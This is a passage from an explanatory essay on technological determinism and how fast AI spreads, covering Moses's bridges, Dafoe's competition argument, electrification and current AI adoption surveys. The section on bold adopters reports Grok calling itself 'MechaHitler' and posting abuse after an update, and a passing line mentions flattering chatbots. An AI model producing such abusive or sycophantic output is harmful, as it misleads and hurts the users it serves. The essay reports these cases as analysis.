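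*Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) examines the story's origins. Winner took it from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, and Caro relied on two interviews. Only one of the interviewees, Sidney Shapiro, had witnessed the order. He was an engineer who worked for Moses, and he recalled the instruction to build the bridges too low for buses. The other, a planner named Lee Koppelman, had measured some bridges much later and inferred the motive.

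Joerges also found that the bridges could have had only a small effect. Parkways almost everywhere in the United States already banned buses, and raising the bridges would have been expensive. Black New Yorkers could reach Long Island's beaches by other routes, yet Jones Beach remained largely white even after many more Black families owned cars. For question 2, this means the pattern persisted among people the bridges didn't block.

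The sociologist Steve Woolgar had a more radical objection. According to Joerges, Woolgar complained in 1991 that Winner presented one effect of the bridges as definitive, when people can tell the story in many ways and dispute what any technology does. Woolgar and Cooper's *Do artefacts have ambivalence?* (1999) responded to Joerges and classed the bridges among the field's "urban legends". Joerges answered in *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999) that they had misunderstood his article and that he hadn't set out to disprove Winner's account. This is surprising because the article's abstract calls the story "counterfactual".

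Woolgar is right that we shouldn't take a claimed effect for granted, but some effects leave little room for interpretation. A tall bus can't pass under a low bridge, however people describe it. Joerges mentions reports of buses occasionally hitting such bridges and having their roofs torn open.

Later measurements gave Caro's witness some support. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* reports that the planning historian Thomas Campanella compared 20 of the original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period and found that Moses's were substantially lower. If buses were banned on the other parkways too, the ban can't explain the difference. Moses may have had another reason, such as cost or appearance, but the discriminatory motive is now more plausible than Joerges allowed. The bridges' effect is still doubtful, because the ban alone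 would have kept the buses out. The bridges would have mattered most if New York had later lifted the ban, because a legislature can repeal a rule much faster than it can raise 200 bridges.

Winner has a better example of deliberate design. In the mid-1880s, Cyrus McCormick II spent an estimated $500,000 on molding machines for a Chicago factory that made harvesting equipment. The machines produced worse castings than the old process, at a higher cost, so efficiency can't explain why the company kept them for three years. Its fight with the skilled molders' union can, because by the time the company abandoned the machines, they had helped McCormick destroy the union.

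Other cases involve no plot. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut costs by roughly $5 to $7 a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 to about 600, while output rose. By the late 1970s, mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. The harvester may not have been the only cause of these changes, because the United States ended its main program for Mexican guest workers in 1964, which gave growers another reason to stop picking by hand.

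Large growers gained, but this doesn't show that anyone designed the machine to help them. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, concluded that the original developers had no such aim. Winner attributes the growers' gains to decades of agricultural research at public universities that favored big farming businesses. This complicates question 3. A smaller, cheaper harvester might have helped family farms, but if nobody paid for the research, nobody had to reject the design, and historians would find no record of a rejection.

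### Testing a claim about AI and jobs

Consider the claim that AI has reduced the hiring of junior programmers in the United States. For question 1, we would check whether hiring fell most at firms that use AI heavily, and whether it fell after they adopted it. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, and higher rates also discourage hiring. For question 2, we would look at similar firms that don't use AI. If junior hiring fell by 20 percent at the first group of firms and by 15 percent at the second, AI would account for about 5 of the 20 points. Even that could be an underestimate, because managers at the second group may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, just as early buyers of numerical control expected to need fewer machinists. For question 3, we would look for firms that kept hiring juniors and trained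 them to use the same tools. If those firms did well, the cuts elsewhere were partly a choice by management. For question 4, we would be careful with what interested parties say. AI companies gain customers if people believe that AI replaces programmers, and an executive who hired too many people in 2021 may find it easier to blame AI for the cuts.

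## Deciding when technology leaves society little choice

Cyclists could refuse a bad bicycle, and machinists in Norway rewrote the programs that ran their machines, but no rich country has decided to do without electricity. Several scholars have therefore tried to work out when technology drives history, rather than whether it does.

The economist Robert Heilbroner made an early attempt to decide when technology leaves society little choice in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He took two claims to test from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives us a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists.

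One claim is that technologies arrive in a fixed order. Heilbroner noted that different inventors often hit on the same idea at about the same time, that most advances are small, and that many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what will be possible in 25 or even 50 years. He also argued that some inventions have to wait for better manufacturing. Hero of Alexandria built a steam-driven device in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needs large, accurate iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit a piston to one in the eighteenth century. Heilbroner thought these points made the claim plausible but didn't prove it. His point about prediction is the weakest, since being willing to predict is no evidence that the predictions would be right. Even if the order is fixed, a society could stop partway through it.

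The other claim is that machinery shapes social relations. A steam-powered mill needed workers in one place at set hours, with managers over them. But the Soviet Union used much the same machinery without capitalists, so Heilbroner concluded that Marx should have written "industrial manager". He also repeated a warning about the typewriter. Engineers credited it with bringing women into offices, but Japan had women office workers and hardly any typewriters. Heilbroner settled on "soft determinism", a phrase he took from William James. In his view, technology strongly affects how people organize production but has much less influence on their politics.

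He then argued that people feel controlled by machines because markets had come to determine which inventions spread, while governments had few means of guiding the process and often believed they shouldn't try. On this account, determinism is roughly true of periods with little public control over technology and false of periods with more.

Part of the quarrel is about the word. In 1990 the political scientist Bruce Bimber separated three things that people call technological determinism:

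- **Norms.** People make efficiency their main standard and stop applying others. A company replaces its support staff with a chatbot because managers look only at cost.
- **Unintended consequences.** People build something and can't foresee or control its effects, as when users fall in love with a chatbot sold as an assistant.
- **Laws.** Given the present state of technology and the laws of nature, only one future is possible, whatever anyone wants.

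Bimber argued that only the claim about laws deserves to be called technological determinism. A society that puts efficiency first could adopt another standard, and an unforeseen effect may still be avoidable. Most statements that AI is "unstoppable" are more believable as claims about norms or side effects than as claims about laws.

### Age, size and scale

The historian Thomas Hughes argued that how much choice a technology leaves society depends on the system's age. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) described Greater London's electricity supply early in the twentieth century, when 65 utilities ran 70 generating stations and supplied current at 10 different frequencies. British engineers were as capable as those in Chicago, which had a single, cheaper system, but politics had shaped London's supply. Laws that Parliament had passed since 1882 kept suppliers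 within parish and county boundaries so that local governments could regulate them or buy them out.

Hughes thought such choices get harder as a system grows, and called this technological momentum. According to *Momentum*, a page on the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's website, a large system tends to keep its direction once people have made and carried out the basic decisions. The reasons include the money already spent on plant, the skills of the staff and the number of people who depend on the system. Hughes's early example was the German chemical industry. Engineers who had learned to make ammonia under high pressure looked for other uses for that skill, and began to make gasoline from coal. By 1933 their employer, IG Farben, had invested so much in this gasoline, which nobody needed at its price, that it accepted a guarantee from the Nazi government.

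Momentum makes it hard for a technological system to change direction, but outside pressure can still force a change. American carmakers had enormous factories for big cars, yet they moved toward smaller ones after the oil embargo of 1973. London's patchwork of electrical systems also gave way, despite its sunk capital and loyal defenders. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, the political scientist Allan Dafoe attributed London's change to costs that became excessive under the pressure of war. He named World War II, but in 1926 Parliament had already set up the board that would build the national grid, so World War I is the better candidate.

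Scholars' conclusions also depend on the scale they study. Thomas Misa, another historian of technology, argued in 1988 that people who study whole societies over long periods tend to conclude that machines make history, while those who study single workshops or firms tend to find choice. Noble found alternatives when he studied how managers and machinists fought over one type of machine. Someone who charts the output of all industrial countries over 200 years sees a trend that individual decisions hardly changed.

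Dafoe accepts this pattern but doesn't think either group is mistaken. He compares them to scientists studying water, some of whom examine wind while others throw rocks. Both correctly explain the ripples they see. A third person notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead, but doesn't know why. The others would be wrong to dismiss this person, but they could fairly ask for a mechanism.

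### Competition as the mechanism

Dafoe tried to supply one in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He observed that critics mostly use the term as an insult for a position almost nobody admits to holding. He proposed using it for a family of claims that give more weight to technology's autonomy and its power to shape society, so that determinism becomes a matter of degree. In the 80,000 Hours interview he described several kinds. One is the politics of design, as in Winner's bridges and the Paris boulevards that planners made straight enough for cavalry to reach a riot. Others are the momentum of large systems, the unplanned effects of inventions, and long-run trends that nobody controls, such as the steady shrinking of transistors. Determinist and constructivist claims can then both be right within limits, which depend mainly on the scale of the analysis.

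Dafoe's mechanism applies at the largest scale. When a technology appears, any group can ignore it. But if one group uses it to become richer or stronger, its neighbors have to adopt the technology too or risk losing their resources to that group. After enough time, the surviving societies all have the technology, even if most of their members never wanted it. White remarked that a new device only opens a door, and Dafoe replies that military and economic competition "forces us through".

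How fast that happens depends on the size of the advantage. If two countries have equal economies that would otherwise not grow, and only one adopts a technology that adds 1 percentage point a year to growth, the adopter's economy will be about 35 percent larger after 30 years. The other country can probably tolerate that gap. If the technology adds 10 points a year, the adopter's economy will be 2.6 times as large as the other's after only ten years. So a forecaster who expects AI to cause explosive growth should also expect countries to have less freedom to decline it.

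Economic competition alone is often mild. In the IMF's *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise* (2025), Frey contrasts the United States, where antitrust action against IBM and AT&T opened markets to new firms, with southern Europe, which stagnated for "two lost decades" during the computer revolution. Computers can't have been the only cause, but although southern European countries lost income by falling behind, they kept their states and most of their institutions. Dafoe himself says military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, which weakens the harsher part of his mechanism.

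The theory is also hard to test, because few governments wait until they lose a war to adopt a weapon. They imagine losing and adopt it in advance, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing airplanes. Dafoe admits that a critic can attribute the same decision to an ideology of national greatness. The beliefs behind these decisions can also be false. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) describes the letter that Leo Szilard drafted and Albert Einstein signed in 1939, warning President Roosevelt about uranium bombs. The United States built the bomb to beat Germany, which never made a sustained effort to build one, so the competition that drove the Manhattan Project was partly imaginary.

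### Japan and the gun

To support the mechanism, Dafoe looked for a society that had given up a military advantage, and chose Japan. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and Japanese armies soon used them in large numbers. After the Tokugawa shoguns, a line of military rulers, took power in 1603, they gathered the gunsmiths in one place and, in Dafoe's telling, paid them not to make guns until the skill was lost. This lasted about 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships that could move against the wind, demonstrated his cannon, and promised to come back with more ships. The shogunate fell within 15 years. The new government sent people abroad to learn Western industry, and by 1905 Japan had defeated Russia in a war.

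The best-known version of the story is *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English, who offered it as proof that a people can give up a weapon. Historians of Japan have doubted much of it. The shoguns licensed and restricted gunmaking but didn't abolish it, and regional lords kept guns in their armories. David Howell has shown that farmers had many guns, which they used against the boar and deer that ate their crops. Samurai may have neglected firearms simply because Japan fought no major war between 1638 and the 1850s.

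If the doubters are right, Japan didn't give up the gun, and the case doesn't support Perrin's moral. Dafoe's mechanism is less affected, because it predicts that people will neglect weapons when competition is weak and rush to improve them when it returns, which is roughly what happened. Competition was weak because the sea kept foreign armies away and a single government held down rivals at home. The case is still only an illustration, because Dafoe was looking for a clean example. A proper test would be to list societies that declined a useful technology and count how many lasted.

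### Applying the conditions to AI

According to this work, whether a technology leaves society little choice depends on how strong the competition is, how much people have already invested in the system, and whether the competitors could agree to refuse it.

The leading AI developers compete intensely for customers, researchers and investors, and the American and Chinese governments both treat AI as a matter of national power. It is less clear how quickly a lead in AI becomes a military advantage. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) studied electricity and concluded that general-purpose technologies change warfare broadly but with long delays, and mainly benefit countries with a strong industrial base in the technology. If AI follows the same pattern, a country could hold back for several years and still catch up, but a short delay could be decisive if AI greatly speeds up its own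 development. Away from the leading developers, the pressure varies. A hospital that won't let AI make diagnoses faces no military threat, and licensing rules may protect it from competitors that would.

AI's sunk investment is large and growing, but some of it is short-lived. Companies typically write off AI chips over about five or six years, whereas a dam or a transmission line lasts for decades. A country that stopped buying chips would therefore lose much of its AI industry's capital fairly soon. Skills and habits last longer. Once a firm has dismissed the people who did a job by hand, it can't easily go back. Dafoe advises asking, at the start of any big investment, whether it will make a different path harder to take later. For AI, that moment is passing sooner in programming than in courts or schools.

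A coordinated refusal is the hardest condition to judge. Suppose a halt works only if every capable developer complies, and each has a 90 percent chance of complying. If their decisions are independent, the halt has a 73 percent chance of holding with three developers and a 35 percent chance with ten. Real developers would watch each other, so the halt would be more likely to hold at the same individual odds. Past treaties have had mixed results. Governments phased out the gases that damage the ozone layer under a 1987 treaty, helped by substitutes and by limits on trade with countries that stayed out. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but secretly ran a huge weapons program.

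One useful similarity between AI and the ozone case is that a handful of firms, such as ASML, TSMC and Nvidia, control the supply of advanced chips. But this advantage may fade. Dafoe notes that the main ideas behind neural networks existed long before computing was cheap enough to exploit them, and that once it is cheap, any doctoral student can experiment. A refusal that depends on scarce computing would therefore get harder to enforce every year.

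Together, the conditions justify a low but nonzero probability that AI development halts worldwide for a decade, and a much higher probability that countries differ greatly in how they use AI. Dafoe's view on this warrants a little caution because at the time of the interview he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if people thought AGI was coming regardless.

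### Is inevitability an assumption?

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that many forecasts of transformative AI depend on an undefended philosophy of history. They distinguish "strong" writers, who treat the transformation as certain, from "weak" ones, who call it probable.

Their example of a strong writer is Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. They say that in *The Coming Wave* (2023) he sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself and sometimes explains it by demand, falling costs and the incentives of company leaders. The objection is a good one, because growth that comes from incentives could stop if the incentives changed. An argument from incentives therefore can't establish that growth is certain.

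It is harder to accuse the philosopher Nick Bostrom of assuming that superintelligence is inevitable. He wrote that it depends on current trends continuing and on its being technically possible, and that neither is guaranteed. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he took his dates from surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini reply that these surveys reintroduce the assumption of inevitability, because about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. That is a reason to distrust the dates, but it doesn't show that Bostrom assumed the outcome. A forecaster can also now judge AI by its performance, without using those surveys.

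Both camps have been misled by relying too confidently on curves. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal extraction, expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a skeptic who prefers curves that level off, predicted in 2005 that internet use would settle at around 72 percent. In the United States it is now about 92 percent.

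Fisher and Severini's most important point is that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to get there first. Dotson (2015) makes the related argument that belief in determinism is a political force and tends to favor elites. If so, leaders who call AI unstoppable are helping to make it unstoppable. But one doubter can't remove the pressure. A depositor who knows that a bank is sound will still lose money if everyone else panics and withdraws. Similarly, a government that thinks the AI race is foolish still has to deal with rivals who are racing. The belief could lose its force only if many governments dropped it together, which brings back the problem of coordination.

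Determinists are right that no single company or country could stop AI by withdrawing, but they tend to conclude, mistakenly, that all of them together could not stop it either. People create competitive pressure, and they have sometimes agreed to limit it.

Constructivists make a different mistake. They show that people had a choice of designs and infer that people could have refused the whole technology. Victorian cyclists chose between high and low wheels, but that doesn't show that Britain could have done without bicycles. Record-playback would have left machinists with more control, but it would still have automated their work. Likewise, a company that could have made its chatbot less flattering could not necessarily have prevented chatbots from being built.

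People may also have some choice over the order in which technologies arrive, even if Heilbroner was right about the broad sequence. Dafoe points out that someone could have invented the seat belt before the car, and he sees safety research on AGI as an attempt to do something similar. He is cautious about how often this can work, because someone has to find two feasible paths, when companies would pay well to know of even one, and then predict where each leads.

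## Judging the argument that AI will spread slowly

A technology may take decades to spread even if no country can refuse it, and a slow spread gives people time to notice and correct harms. Part I of Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains why they expect AI to spread this slowly, no matter how quickly researchers improve its methods.

### From a new model to a changed economy

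The argument traces AI through the stages described earlier, from invention to innovation, adoption and diffusion. Narayanan's slides for a talk on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay list a way to measure each stage and the things that slow it down.

| Stage | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | Trials with professionals | Capable systems are often unreliable |
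| Early adoption | Surveys of use | People need time to learn, and errors can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Economic statistics | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

The gap between methods and products is widest where mistakes do the most harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar loop, in which a better car could drive on more roads and so collect better data. This took them over two decades, because they couldn't let a bad car learn through repeated crashes. Small errors also add up over long tasks. An AI agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes a 20-step task correctly only 36 percent of the time.

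Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is slowest where an error could ruin someone's life. They compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One good reason for caution is that a sepsis-detection tool from the medical software company Epic seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

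High scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, hide these problems and tend to make AI look more useful than it is. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work isn't answering exam questions. A model that sorts legal requests by area of law is easy to grade because each request has a correct answer. Court filings are harder to grade because they have no single correct answer, but automating that kind of work would change the profession far more.

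Finally, an organization has to change before it benefits much from AI. Staff have to work out what the product is good for and who should check its output. Much of what they know is unwritten, so each organization may have to learn separately. Slow adoption could also slow the earlier stages, if AI has to learn from practice once it has learned what it can from the internet. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that each round of AI progress would then have to wait until people had widely deployed the one before. The article also says that an AI that became superhuman at programming might avoid this wait, because it might acquire general skills and then need little feedback from other kinds of work.

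### The electric factory

The best-known historical support comes from electricity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David tried to explain why American productivity had grown so slowly while firms were buying computers, and pointed out that something similar had happened with electric power. Thomas Edison began selling electricity from a central station in 1882, and a year later electric motors were driving factory machines. Yet by 1900, motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Their share was a little over half by about 1920, and *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) puts it at about 78 percent by 1929.

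Productivity lagged even further behind, because factories at first used the new motors in the old way. In a steam-powered factory, the engine turned long steel shafts under the ceilings, and belts connected every machine to a shaft. The machines had to stand in rows beside the shafts, which all turned all day even if only one machine was in use. The first factories to electrify usually replaced the engine with a large motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts.

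The large gains came after engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and house them in lighter, single-story buildings. David found that many owners waited because their old factories still worked and replacing them early would have lost money.

The benefits of electrification came late. By Devine's figures, output per hour of work in American manufacturing rose by 28 percent in the 20 years from 1899 to 1919, then by 72 percent in the ten years to 1929. David estimated that growth in electric motor capacity could account for about half of the acceleration in total factor productivity in the 1920s.

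This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how long the delay can be. But the delay ended abruptly. In 1919, someone extrapolating from the previous two decades would have expected output per hour to rise by about 13 percent over the next ten years, and it rose by more than five times as much. A long period of ordinary growth is therefore poor evidence that the next decade will be ordinary. Some causes of the delay, such as solid old buildings and expensive current, were also specific to electricity. David warned against taking the analogy between electricity and computers too literally.

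The political scientist Jeffrey Ding extends the argument to the power of nations. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that countries get ahead economically more by spreading general-purpose technologies widely than by inventing them or dominating the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding argues that this happened because America trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, who took machine tools and interchangeable parts into one industry after another. Kapoor uses Ding's work in *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation* to argue that AI will affect the economy when many sectors adopt it, not when a laboratory announces it. Ding's main evidence comes from only three industrial revolutions and concerns economic leadership over decades, so it doesn't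 show how quickly a government could use an invention for a purpose that doesn't depend on wide adoption.

### Bold adopters and software updates

The AI Futures Project objects that courts and hospitals are among the most cautious adopters, while the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads. Its first example is Grok, xAI's chatbot. After a July 2025 update that the group describes as untested, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. xAI took it down briefly, but millions of people went on asking it factual questions afterward.

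The group also argues that people can adopt AI without going through institutions. Epic's sepsis tool needed meetings, contracts and training sessions, but a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT only has to type in the treatment plan. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a product to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its effects depend on how many people use it, for how long and for what. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. They also note that almost a year after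 OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day.

The last figure supports their case less than it seems to. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the use of thinking models rose dramatically after GPT-5 began to choose between models automatically. This happened because OpenAI had changed a default, not because users had learned anything new. So adoption that seems slow because people are slow to learn is sometimes slow because of a badly designed menu, which a company can fix with one update.

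People can also use AI on devices they already own. A factory owner who wanted electric power in 1900 had to buy motors and wire the building, while an office worker today already has a laptop and an internet connection. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this removes a bottleneck, but they think it has made diffusion only slightly faster. They argue that it mainly makes adoption *feel* fast, because people have to decide about each new use as soon as they hear of it.

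Unlike the dynamo, AI may also help with its own installation. A language model can write the code that connects it to a firm's accounts, draft the training manual and answer the staff's questions. The AI Futures Project expects more advanced AI to help companies through bureaucratic obstacles too. This should shorten delays caused by a lack of know-how, but it will help less where people have conflicting interests or someone has to accept legal liability. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, and more advice would probably not have changed that.

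The group also objects to the idea of speed limits. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades that self-driving cars took can't be a fixed minimum. Current AI needs far more examples than a person does, but the group sees no reason why future AI shouldn't learn as much from each example as people do, or more. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the limit is permanent, but it doesn't help us predict when the limit will change. Some delays also have nothing to do with learning from examples. Researchers who want to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years have to follow patients for that long.

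### Counting users and counting hours

The two sides disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now, partly because they count different things. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans about their use of generative AI since August 2024. Their paper *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) reports that 27 percent of workers had used it for work in the previous week, but only 10 percent used it every workday. Their newer results appear in Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) and the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. The main source on firms is a Census Bureau survey that comes out every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives recent national totals, and Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts the results by size of firm.

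| What the figure counts (United States) | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI | 45% (August 2024) | 62% (May 2026) | Equitable Growth |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% (third quarter of 2024) | 39.2% (second quarter of 2026) | FRED Blog |
| Work hours in which people used it | 4.1% (same period) | 6.3% (same period) | FRED Blog |
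| Work hours it saved | 1.6% (same period) | 2.2% (same period) | FRED Blog |
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (September–October 2026) | Kent Applied |
| Firms with at least 250 employees that did so | about 30% (February 2026) | 40.7% (October 2026) | Willison |

The highest figure in the last column is 28 times the lowest, so a writer can make AI use look widespread or marginal by choosing which accurate figure to cite. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that hours of use matter more for economic effects than the number of users. The 2.2 percent of hours saved is about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, and is based on people's own estimates of the time they saved.

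But the data on hours are not enough to establish how fast AI is spreading. The share of hours rose by 2.2 percentage points in seven quarters. If it keeps rising by the same number of points each year, it will reach half of all work hours in about 35 years. If it keeps growing by the same percentage, about 28 percent a year, it will get there in a little over eight years. Seven quarters is too short a period to show which projection is right, and much of the argument over whether AI's spread is "normal" depends on the answer.

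The figures for firms also need care because the Census Bureau counts a bakery and a bank as one firm each. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but 32 percent when firms were weighted by employment. Most of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. At about the same time, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). The figure for workers is higher partly because employees use AI before their employers do. Bonney and her colleagues found employees using it in 23 percent of firms, which supports the AI Futures Project's claim that AI bypasses institutions.

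The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives a much higher figure, with over half of businesses paying for AI by September 2026. But this figure comes from the spending records of businesses that use Ramp, a corporate card company, and those businesses may not be typical. It also leaves out free tools.

Changing a survey question can make AI adoption appear to rise or fall when it hasn't. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10 percent said yes. When it began asking about use in any business function, the figure jumped to about 18 percent, as Tabarrok (2026) explains in *AI and Employment*. On October 19, 2026, after a presidential order, the bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. Willison calls it an open question whether the new wording will affect the answers,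 so a sudden change in the next few results would be hard to interpret.

The more detailed data mostly support the diffusion argument. The share of workers who use AI is at least a fifth in more than 80 percent of occupations, but it exceeds half for fewer than 3 percent of tasks. Equitable Growth calls this use widespread but shallow. Medical secretaries use AI much less than researchers had predicted from the content of their work (16.8 percent, compared with a predicted 61 percent), apparently because they handle sensitive records. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, as we would expect if learning takes time. In *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), adoption in Europe and the United States was closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage AI use, so organizations also seem to affect adoption.

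In the autumn of 2026, 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, which is above the national rate. This doesn't refute the claim about dangerous uses, because a clinic that uses AI to transcribe notes counts as an adopter. But it means we can't infer much from a sector's adoption rate about how much risk its members are taking.

### Does adoption look ordinary?

In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) uses research on how people adopt technologies to argue that AI will spread slowly. Vinsel, who studies technology and society, spoke on the subject at a conference of historians in November and wrote in an introduction to the published remarks that adoption patterns had so far been "totally normal, and boring even".

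In Vinsel's account, adoption is a social process in which information spreads and people learn. Early adopters show others what a tool can do, and the others try it to see whether it works for them. Most people wait until a tool is clearly useful and easy to use. Hype encourages people to experiment, but they trust their own experience more and stop using purchases that disappoint them. When a boss orders staff to use a tool, the boss is the adopter. Vinsel thinks historians already know that AI is useful for their research, so the account doesn't dismiss AI.

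This account fits the surveys well. Nearly half of workers use AI, usually for a few tasks, and they use it more as they gain experience. But the account would also fit adoption that took five years or 50, because it describes the order of events but not their speed. The speed depends on how quickly a tool becomes useful and easy to use. If AI improves as fast as the AI Futures Project expects, even Vinsel's cautious majority could adopt it quickly, for ordinary reasons. The account also assumes that people decide what to use, and that assumption is less safe with software that acts on its own.

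### Paid projects and jobs

Both camps can use the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. This test is much closer to real work than a bar exam is. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Later agents may do far better, so the index is more useful for tracking change than for judging AI's limits.

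A fast rise in this score would weaken one step of the diffusion argument. In 2025, it was reasonable to say that AI did well on exams but badly on the messy work people pay for. If agents soon succeeded on a large share of the projects, that gap would have closed quickly, at least for projects that a client can describe in advance and receive as files. The index doesn't cover jobs that depend on a long relationship with a client or on knowledge that nobody has written down.

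Such a rise could still fit another step of the argument, that adoption lags behind useful ability. The share of American firms using AI rose by only about 7 percentage points between November 2025 and early October 2026.

A simple calculation shows why adoption might lag and then catch up suddenly. Suppose a professional charges $200 for a project, an AI agent costs $10, and checking its work costs $50. If the work isn't good enough, the client hires the professional after all. Trying the AI first then costs $255 on average if it succeeds 2.5 percent of the time, $220 at 20 percent, and $180 at 40 percent. With these invented prices, clients would still save money by going straight to the professional after the success rate rose from 2.5 to 20 percent, but would have reason to try the AI first by the time it reached 40 percent.

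Firms report little effect on jobs so far. Tabarrok reports that in the Census Bureau's survey of November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 percent of firms said AI hadn't changed their total employment over the previous six months, and the rest were almost evenly split between increases and decreases. But most firms weren't using AI at all, so the survey is better evidence of how far AI had spread than of its effects where firms use it heavily. Bonney and her colleagues found that firms with more AI in their business functions tended to have declining employment, though that doesn't prove AI was the cause. A sharp change in one occupation can also be invisible in a national figure, as the change in Yorkshire's wool trade was in national output. Call centers would be a likely place to look, since the work is conversation and employers are eager to cut its cost.

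### Harms that need only a few users

The diffusion argument is strongest against forecasts of sudden change across the whole economy. The share of American work hours in which people use AI would have to grow by about 68 percent a year to reach half by the middle of 2030, and so far it has grown by about 28 percent a year. Growth could speed up that much if AI quickly became worth using for many more tasks, but anyone who predicts this should explain why firms would adopt it so much faster. The claim that adoption will take several decades is weaker because it relies on a few earlier technologies, most of which needed new equipment that users of AI don't have to buy.

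When people use the argument that AI will spread slowly to claim that AI is safe, their main error is to assume that the risk depends on the average adopter. Slow diffusion through the economy doesn't limit a harm that needs only a few users or one laboratory. Nuclear fission, for example, spread through the economy slowly. Physicists achieved the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942, and in 1970 nuclear plants still produced less than 2 percent of American electricity. But the United States had destroyed two cities with nuclear weapons by August 1945.

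The same applies to misuse. Suppose one user in a million would try to use AI to commit mass murder. That would be about 100 people among 100 million users, or about 10 among 10 million. Slower adoption helps, but 10 may still be too many, and people with such plans have a strong reason to be among the first 10 million users.

The AI Futures Project bases its case on governments, armed forces and the AI companies themselves, which can use each new model immediately. The group cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department signed $800 million of contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025, more than a year earlier than in the group's scenario. The armed forces won't necessarily adopt AI as slowly as a typical firm, though a contract doesn't show that they use it well or for anything dangerous.

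Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a laboratory or an army that uses a model is also deploying it, and that people can still intervene. That may be true, but their evidence of slow adoption comes from ordinary firms, professions and households, so it doesn't support this reply. They have to rely instead on their separate arguments about control and defenses against misuse. A forecaster who uses adoption figures should therefore first ask how many adopters the outcome requires. Mass unemployment requires millions, so the figures on hours are a good place to start, but a catastrophe might require only one company, in which case the national adoption rate is nearly irrelevant.

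## Judging the argument that companies and states are the real danger

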